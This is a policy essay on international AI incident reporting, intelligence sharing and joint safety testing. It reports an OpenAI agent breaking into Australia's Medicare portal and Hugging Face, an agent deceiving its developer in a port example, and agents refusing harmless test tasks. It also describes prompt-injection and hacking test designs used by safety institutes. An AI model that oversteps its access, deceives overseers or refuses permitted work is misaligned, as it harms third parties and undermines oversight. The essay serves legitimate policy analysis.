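| EU, "serious incident" | Probably not | The port recovered, and the model was still in testing |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes, but not as a serious one | The cranes stopped |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Possibly | The agent deceived its developer |

If a falling container had killed a dockworker, the case would meet the severity test in all three definitions, though the European exemption for testing might still apply. The definitions agree fairly well about cases of severe harm but poorly about near misses, which a warning system depends on. An agent that deceives its developer today but does little harm may be the best available sign of what a more capable agent will do next year.

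Washington and Beijing, which have not yet set a threshold for their channel, could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on a severity scale instead of a single threshold. Nuclear regulators already rate events from one to seven on an international scale, so they can report a minor fault at a power station without calling it a disaster. The OECD's grades are a start, and China's rules for reporting cyber incidents also sort them by severity. An escaped agent that did no damage might rate a one and require only a short message, while the Rotterdam case might rate a three and require a telephone call. Governments would still argue about the ratings, but they would do so after the warning had arrived.

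### Who decides what counts as a risk

Sceptics argue that choosing which dangers to list is itself an exercise of power. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) writes that decisions about what counts as a risk or an opportunity inevitably reflect political assumptions about the role AI should play. For example, the UN panel's report warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also presents the worldwide spread of AI as desirable, which would bring those same companies more customers. The report offers little support to a government that doubts whether its schools need AI at all.

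Definitions can also shift blame. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the panel defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. If an agent breaks into a hospital, this wording makes it easier to blame the agent than the company that released it. The panel writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so the omission may be careless rather than deliberate. But other governments will borrow the definition, and some may write it into liability laws.

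Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the report's priorities. They find that it gives much more space to frontier models and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but argue that without a published method, readers cannot tell whether the panel put catastrophe first because of the evidence or because of who its members were.

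This argument is stronger than the general claim that all risk assessment is political. Bengio's distinction between facts and preferences works well for questions such as how often a model finds software flaws. It does not help much in deciding whether the panel should spend its six weeks on software flaws or on fraud, because that depends on whose losses matter most.

Broad membership partly answers the sceptics, and it appears to have made a difference. The report points out that safety measures built for English may fail elsewhere, and gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money. It also describes translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A group drawn only from American and Chinese laboratories might easily have missed both. Ressa said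 that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. This is encouraging, but 40 people who applied for the job were likely to work together more easily than 193 governments would.

The panel has done less on open methods, the other part of the reply. The resolution that created it did not explain how it should set its rules of procedure, because, Oweke writes, governments could not agree on detailed principles. Tucker and colleagues found no published account of how the members weigh evidence or settle disagreements, no declarations of individual members' interests and no figures for the donations that support the work. The named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline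 Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses.

This gives any government that dislikes the findings an easy excuse to reject them, though none of it shows that they are wrong. Most of the remedies Tucker and colleagues propose are cheap. The panel could publish its method, state how confident it is in each finding, print minority views beside the majority's and have a standing committee handle conflicts of interest. Member states could pay into a common fund so that no single donor's money supports a particular report. A Chinese or American official who rejected a finding would then have to identify a mistake in the reasoning, which is harder than complaining about who paid for it.

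## Why states and companies withhold what they know

A common severity scale for AI incidents would help only if people reported them. OpenAI says that in 2026 it promptly told the United States about weaknesses its models had found in the encryption that protects the internet. But that same year it took about a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had got into a government website, and it sent the news to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

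Governments also withhold information. An agency may want to protect a spy or keep an advantage over a rival. Officials may expect blame for bad news, or worry that whoever they tell will pass it on. Some governments have nothing to share because the company that has the information has not told them.

### Protecting sources and methods

Suppose a French intelligence agency has gained access to a criminal gang's server and sees the gang preparing an AI-assisted attack on hospitals in Peru. A detailed warning would help the hospitals. But if the gang heard about the warning, it could work out that somebody was reading its files and move to another server, and France would no longer see the gang's next targets. France might therefore send a vague warning, which a busy official in Lima could easily ignore.

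In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied the same problem in nuclear politics. They argue that international organizations, long valued by scholars for making information public, can also be useful because they keep secrets. A state often wants others to know that a rival is breaking the rules, but doesn't want to reveal how it found out. It can give its evidence in confidence to an organization that analyses it and acts on it without revealing the source. In a later chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they limit this argument to "properly equipped" organizations.

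Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell. The IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may account for only part of the fall.

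In a closed session in February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's governing board satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site. The photographs suggested that North Korea was hiding stores of nuclear waste. The board gave North Korea a month to grant access, and North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The secret evidence persuaded other governments to act together, but it did not get inspectors into the buildings.

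Confidential sharing also gives influence to the states that have the most intelligence, because they choose what the organization sees. Carnegie and Carson note this drawback, along with the conflict between secrecy and an international body's commitment to openness. The organization may also receive bad evidence. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and its staff soon found they were forged. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for the agencies that supply it and the inspectors who receive it, but is critical to checking compliance with arms control agreements.

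No international AI body has comparable experience. The UN's scientific panel has no inspectors, so France could not expect it to act on secret information about a criminal gang.

A government may stay silent even when it has no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because everyone learns how common cheating is and other states feel more threatened by the cheats. If Washington announced that ten developers had broken a ban on certain experiments, an eleventh might conclude that nobody took the ban seriously, and a rival state's army might start experiments of its own. Governments that understand this publicize violations selectively. Other states then underestimate how often the rules are broken, which makes it harder to reach a shared understanding of risk.

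### Keeping an advantage over rivals

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and these jobs conflict when it finds a software flaw. If it tells the manufacturer, the fix protects everyone who uses the software, including the people the NSA wants to spy on. It can go on spying by keeping quiet, but that leaves American hospitals with the same flaw.

The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years. Somebody then stole the tool that exploited it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it. NotPetya's developers built the tool into their malware, which helped it spread.

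AI probably makes it less valuable to keep a software flaw secret. If a rival's models have a 10% chance each month of finding the same flaw, the chance that the rival still hasn't found it after a year is only 28% (0.9^12). A government that expects to lose its advantage within months has less reason to keep the flaw secret and leave its own hospitals exposed. But AI can also find many more flaws, and an agency with hundreds of them might keep the few it values most and report the rest.

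### The arithmetic of leaks

A state may be willing to share a secret with friendly states but not with the friends of those states. Suppose each member of a group has a 2% chance of leaking a secret within a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each member's chance of leaking and n is the number of members. The table gives the results for two states, ten states and all 193 UN members over three periods.

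| Members | No leak in a month | No leak in a year | No leak in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 45% |
| 193 | 72% | 2% | Almost zero |

A group of 35 or more members has a less than even chance of keeping the secret for a year. For the whole UN to be as safe as the group of ten, each member's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.1%, roughly a twentieth of the figure assumed here.

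How long a secret has to last matters as much as how many people know it. If engineers can repair a flaw in a month, a government could warn every UN member and still have a fairly good chance of keeping the details secret until then. Replacing a country's encryption takes years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to have switched to new encryption by the end of 2030, about four years away, and even the group of ten would probably leak the secret in that time.

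In practice, some states are more careful than others, and leaks can share a cause. If one of the ten members had a 30% chance of leaking in a year and the other nine stayed at 2%, the group's chance of keeping the secret would fall from 82% to 58%. Leaving out that member would improve the group's chance more than halving a group of careful members would. If all the members stored the secret with the same cloud company, one break-in could expose it even if the group were small.

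### Who knew about the encryption weaknesses

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American AI companies began discussing encryption privately with the government in the summer, months before the NSA's public warning of 2 December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

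The news alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused, but the matter stayed secret for months.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that two other US bodies joined the NSA in the warning of 2 December, which gave no details of the discoveries. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not say when the agency had learned of it, and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

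On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement, most of which appears in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, they said each had independently found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that they withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

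| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The models' progress in the mathematics, and then the weaknesses | Progress from the summer; the date of the weaknesses is secret |
| Britain's cyber agency | Enough to judge that the discovery was valid | By 3 December |
| The public, and governments without a briefing | That some encryption in use had become less secure | 2 December |
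| The same people | That Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses | 5 December |

Other allies seem to have known much less than Britain. On 3 December, EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). But Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian article relaying Politico's reporting, describes officials who had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europeans to get the key facts only after a delay. The EU therefore agreed with Washington largely on trust, without the common evidence needed for a shared understanding.

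Britain probably could not have helped, because it would have needed American consent to brief France or the Netherlands. Intelligence agencies normally need permission from the agency that supplied a secret before they pass it on, and this would have applied even though the three European countries had promised in Paris a few weeks earlier to share information about AI risks. The US-China incident channel might not have applied either, because a weakness in mathematics is not obviously an "incident".

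The case for secrecy here is fairly good. Naming the weak algorithms would show attackers where to look and would not change the advice to switch to newer encryption. But a ministry that cannot replace everything at once needs to know what to replace first. The NSA published guidance telling operators of sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods, including some common on websites. A foreign ministry could read it for clues but would not know which of those methods the new discoveries affected.

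Some governments also have reason to question the NSA's motives, because weak encryption helps it read other countries' messages. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Nothing public suggests that Washington delayed the 2026 warning to spy, but governments that bought those machines would want more than a general assurance.

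Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have disagreed with the NSA about how much delay was useful. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Their statement suggested that they were continuing. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. If that is right, secrecy only delays adversaries, and countries that do not know what to repair cannot make full use of the delay.

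### Punishment for honest reporting

On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and many others soon imposed restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing it for the country's skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists later found the variant in a sample taken in the Netherlands on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report.

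The International Health Regulations clearly require states to report outbreaks, but offer weak protection against the travel restrictions that can follow. Other governments must avoid restrictions heavier than the danger warrants and explain significant ones to the WHO, but they face no penalty for ignoring these rules.

South Africa reported the variant anyway. Its laboratories could recognize the variant quickly, and its scientists were used to sharing their data. It would also have gained very little by staying silent, since laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant. The regulations further reduce the benefit of withholding information by allowing the WHO to take up reports from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them.

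After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until 28 April, when it issued a short statement after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it the same day. The convention requires a state to immediately warn the countries an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and to tell them the accident's time, place and nature.

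The nuclear convention has no inspectors or fines. It works mainly because other countries' instruments detect large releases of radiation, which makes hiding one nearly impossible. Small releases are easier to deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, and scientists traced its likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible and never reported an accident. It could also have argued that the convention did not apply, because the levels in Europe were harmless and states must report only releases that could matter for safety in another country.

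A country that reports an accident honestly can still suffer economic harm. Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, and many governments restricted imports of Japanese food. But Japan would have faced those restrictions anyway, because nobody could have missed the accident.

Comparing the harm a government or company expects from reporting with the harm it expects from staying silent explains much of this behaviour. The expected harm from silence is the harm of being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If being caught would do four times as much harm as reporting, a government or company that cares only about harm to itself will report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. That chance was close to 100% for Omicron and Chernobyl, but it may be very low for an AI agent that quietly reads some files and leaves.

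Governments can encourage reporting by protecting those who report, punishing concealment, or getting better at noticing intrusions. Better detection is the least common of these proposals in AI diplomacy, though it is what made the nuclear convention work.

### How Australia learned of the OpenAI agent

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get unpublished data from a health institute. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian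 government health portal* (2026) reported.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and the company later reviews its earlier tests |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Australian intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
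| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the intrusion |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the intrusion public |

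Ministers dated the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days from then to the email.

The prime minister's office heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. A law requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would have saved about 26 days. The deadline would start at discovery, so only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the first 54 days.

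OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. This is a common and fairly respectable reason for delay, since an early report may be wrong. But in the meantime, the portal's flaw remained open to other attackers. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit a newly detected flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A short message in August would have let Services Australia start looking a month earlier, even without an explanation of how the agent got in.

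OpenAI also had an easier way to tell the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email, and later said Altman had not mentioned the intrusion. Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about it.

The Australian government also managed how the news came out. In the emails, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the intrusion before ministers were ready to. A government can reasonably stay silent for a few days while technicians check for other intruders, but if it delays for the sake of presentation, it is doing on a smaller scale what it accuses the company of doing.

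The break-in at Hugging Face came to light much sooner, because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and defended itself. Even so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. The review that followed led OpenAI to the Australian intrusion, which it might otherwise never have found. So a warning about one incident can expose others, including some the company itself has missed.

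Different incentives may help explain why OpenAI treated Washington and Canberra differently. Telling the NSA about weaknesses in encryption showed how capable OpenAI's models were. The company also already worked with American officials, who had shown in June that they could take a company's models off the market. Telling Australia meant admitting a failure to a government that had noticed nothing and had no law requiring the report. This does not prove that OpenAI weighed these incentives, but a company that did would have had little reason to tell Australia quickly.

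### Australia's 18 recommendations

Albanese's government ordered a rapid review and, on 10 November, accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the three recommendations most directly related to reporting.

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider making companies report AI safety problems within a fixed time, including misbehaviour by models and cyber incidents involving agents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who come forward. This recommendation cites Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information a company gives them about a cyberattack. Recommendation 8 is that officials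 consider changes to the criminal law, possibly including an offence for a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model caused.

Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the document creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that could fine companies and test their models. It also promised national standards by the end of 2026 for how companies should notify it.

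Recommendations 4 and 8 conflict. Protection would encourage companies to report incidents, while a new offence could strongly discourage them, because a company that reported a break-in by its agent would be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Parliament could reduce the conflict by punishing late reports more heavily than the incident itself. The government seems to be considering a similar approach, since, according to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

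According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of breaches by their agents, and would welcome a law requiring them to report these breaches. They may well mean it, because if only one company reports its failures, its products look more dangerous than those of its rivals. A law that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage.

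Australia requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. But that duty falls on the victim, who in this case did not know of the incident. Requiring developers to report incidents would fill this gap for a company like OpenAI, which wants to do business in Australia, but it would be much harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no customers or staff there.

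### Reporting duties in the United States and China

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the laws of those two countries largely determine what other governments can learn from them.

| Place | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Nobody, as a general rule for AI incidents | None |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
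| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| China | Network operators, for serious cyber incidents | Between one and four hours for most operators |
| Australia | No AI developers yet | Not yet set |

A 2022 US law instructed officials to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. Like the Australian rule, it covers victims, not the developers of the model. No federal law required OpenAI to tell the US government about the intrusion in Australia, or required the US government to tell the Australian government if it found out.

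California's law might not have helped either, because nobody was hurt, as in the Rotterdam example. Companies send their reports to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them out of public records. The state can forward them to the federal government but has no duty to warn foreign governments.

The NSA probably knows more than these laws suggest. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realizes, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why the administration keeps it hidden. Similar secrecy worked well enough for encryption, at least for the United States and Britain. But other governments cannot learn from rejections they never hear about, and the next administration could drop the practice without outsiders noticing.

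China has stricter reporting rules but spreads responsibility across several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration supervises public chatbots and receives reports of serious cyber incidents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology collects reports of software flaws. The police investigate cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign spying. An escaped AI agent could concern all four, and news of it would still have to reach Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade negotiators, who handle the AI dialogue with Washington.

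Chinese companies also have reason to be careful about warning foreigners. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that companies worldwide use. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, as security researchers usually do. China's industry ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese developer whose agent got into an Australian website would have to work out which ministry to tell first, and could get into trouble at home if it told the Australian government before that ministry.

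## Whether dangerous findings can be compared and shared safely

In autumn 2024, government testers in Singapore, Britain and the United States gave the same AI model the same maths test. The Singaporean team recorded 89.9% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The model and the questions were public, so nobody had a reason to hide anything, yet a government that received all three results would not have known which to believe. Better incentives to report, like those Australia is considering, would therefore solve only part of the problem. Results about weapons or hacking are even harder to share, because releasing them could itself cause harm.

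### One model, three scores

All three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Singaporean and American teams used the same eight examples.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams found the cause by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. They had set different limits on answer length, and a tight limit can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion. They had also used different methods to extract the final answer, and an extraction program can miss a right answer that is phrased unexpectedly. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, a difference of about 80 answers on the full test of 1,319 questions.

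The teams got different scores on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, though none of them had made a mistake. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model will make something up. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, and it scored 82.7. The British team gave the same model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore's team gave basic instructions and four examples, and got 77.5. The American score measured what the model could do with expert help, while the British score was probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

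If a law restricted models that scored above 80, this model would be restricted under the American score but not the British one. The American approach is better for judging misuse, since a determined attacker will also refine the instructions. But a ministry choosing software for its clerks would learn more from the British score.

### The network and its joint tests

The three teams belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In late 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and DSIT, the British technology ministry, announced that Britain would coordinate it. The public repository promised in Paris will be useful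 only if such institutes can produce comparable results.

The network has published three joint exercises. The first included the maths and reading tests. The second, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine of them besides English, from Cantonese to Telugu. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools as well as generate text. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on hacking.

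In the fraud and leak tests, an agent might have to summarize a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. It passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction. The hacking tests set puzzles in which the agent had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Between them, the exercises show how much each choice by the testers can matter. (A token is a small piece of text, and testers limit how many a model may use.)

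| What the testers varied | What happened to the results |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The American and British scores on the reading test were 9.4 points apart |
| Language | The larger agent's rate of safe behaviour ranged from about 33% to 57% across nine languages |
| Tools | Without its Python tool, one agent used about 120 times as many tokens on the easier hacking test |
| Time allowed | Doubling one agent's limit to 5 million tokens hardly improved its success at hacking |
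| Grading | AI graders disagreed with human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language |

If extra time hardly helps, two countries with different budgets can still compare their scores, at least for models as weak as these. The grading is less reassuring, because AI graders were usually more lenient than humans, though they were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. Human graders recognized this as malicious, but AI graders marked it as harmless. The two disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so countries where people speak those languages should be especially wary of automated scores.

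A "pass rate" can also measure something other than safety. In the fraud and leak tests, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and could fail if it was unable to use its tools properly. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A government that saw only the low pass rates might think the agents were more dangerous than they were.

Faults in the test can make a model look safer than it is. The instructions for one hacking puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could often have worked around the fault, and a better model probably would, so a country that relied on such a test could badly underestimate what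 the next release can do.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On the easier hacking test, one agent had mixed results on 57% of the puzzles, solving each on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One institute could truthfully report 20% and another 89% for the same model. An attacker who needs to get in only once would care about the larger number.

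### Who ran the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each of the ten members did in these exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

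The study does not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. But a country that only contributes questions and receives a score has to trust whoever ran the test, and cannot repeat it when the next model comes out. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Their recommendation seems right for a network that wants its members to share an understanding of risk, although it would make the exercises slower and more expensive.

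The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. The models tested in the third are much less capable than those that companies released in 2026, so its lessons about method are now more useful than its scores. None of the three exercises seems to have tested whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and a common test for that would be the hardest to share.

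The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since turned to written guidance. Its members finished *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance recommends that testers always grade answers in the same way, but vary the instructions when they want to find out the most a model can do. This would have settled the argument over the reading test. But the guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for security: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, indicates that agents will get particular attention next.

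### How much of a result to release

If the French institute found that a new model gives useful answers about growing a dangerous virus, it could share a great deal or very little of what it found with Peru's health ministry.

| What the institute releases | What the ministry can do with it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Delay using the model, or ask for more information | The name of a helpful model |
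| A score with its margin of error | Compare the model with others, and with human experts if the institute tested them | Knowledge of which model is the most helpful |
| A description of the test: its subjects, its length, who checked it and the model's settings | Judge how far to trust the score | A general idea of what testers look for |
| Edited examples, without names or steps | Understand what kind of help the model gave, and train its own testers | Clues that might add up |
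| The full test, with the model's answers | Repeat the test and check the grading | The dangerous advice itself |

For most decisions, the ministry needs only the first three. The margin of error is important but easy to overlook. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, it could plausibly score between 74% and 89%. If another model scores 87%, the ministry in Lima should not conclude that the second model is more dangerous.

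The Canadian guidance separates three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without being able to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the testing network, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need nearly everything, including the exact wording that got past the safeguards, because it has to repair them. When testers cannot release dangerous questions, ISED recommends that they explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps add artificial examples.

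Publishing even a plain "fail" can be hazardous. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the institute can delay publication until the company has fixed the problem. If the model is open-weight, would-be attackers can learn from the announcement which model to download, but saying nothing leaves health ministries unaware of a model that attackers may find for themselves. A private warning to governments and to companies that sell DNA would probably be best at first, though the news would be hard to keep secret for long.

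Cyber findings usually become safer to share over time. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain brand of hospital scanner, the manufacturer needs the full details at once and hospitals need to know which scanners to disconnect, but everyone else can wait. Once hospitals have installed a repair, the institute can publish almost everything for other testers to learn from. There is no comparable repair for the human body, so details about a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 fall in between, because a repair exists but will take years to install.

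Another reason to keep the questions secret is that, if they appear online, they may end up in the next model's training data, and the model could then score well from memory. ISED suggests holding back a large proportion of a test for this reason. But secrecy also makes it harder for another country to check the result.

Governments have only begun to agree on these rules. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. In February 2026 the network still listed what to share as an open question, according to UK AISI. The Canadian advice followed that summer, but it sets out principles, and each institute still has to decide which of its findings are too dangerous to send.

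### Testing a secret model with a secret test

Even the best-equipped foreign testers can suddenly lose access to a model. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. Britain's institute therefore lost its early access, then regained it in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan was confident of testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work.

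Technology can remove one reason a government might refuse to allow testing, the fear that a foreign tester will copy the model, though it cannot force the government to agree. Testers also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass, and a question written by an intelligence agency might reveal what the agency knows. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that existing methods serve testers especially poorly.

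Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to protect both. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. If China wanted to convince the United States that a Chinese model refuses requests for help with nerve agents, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The two governments agree on the software that will run in the enclave, and on what it may release, such as a single score.
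2. The enclave starts up and creates a digital lock. The chip signs a statement of exactly what software is running and which lock belongs to it.
3. Each government checks the signature. The Chinese developer then locks its model and sends it in, and the American testers do the same with their questions.
4. The enclave opens both, and calculates a "hash" of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
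5. It runs the test, releases only the agreed score and signs a record that ties the score to the two hashes.
6. When people later use the model, another enclave can prove that it has the same hash. The developer cannot pass the test with a safe version and then sell a different one through that service.

The Americans would learn the score without seeing the model, and the Chinese would never see the questions.

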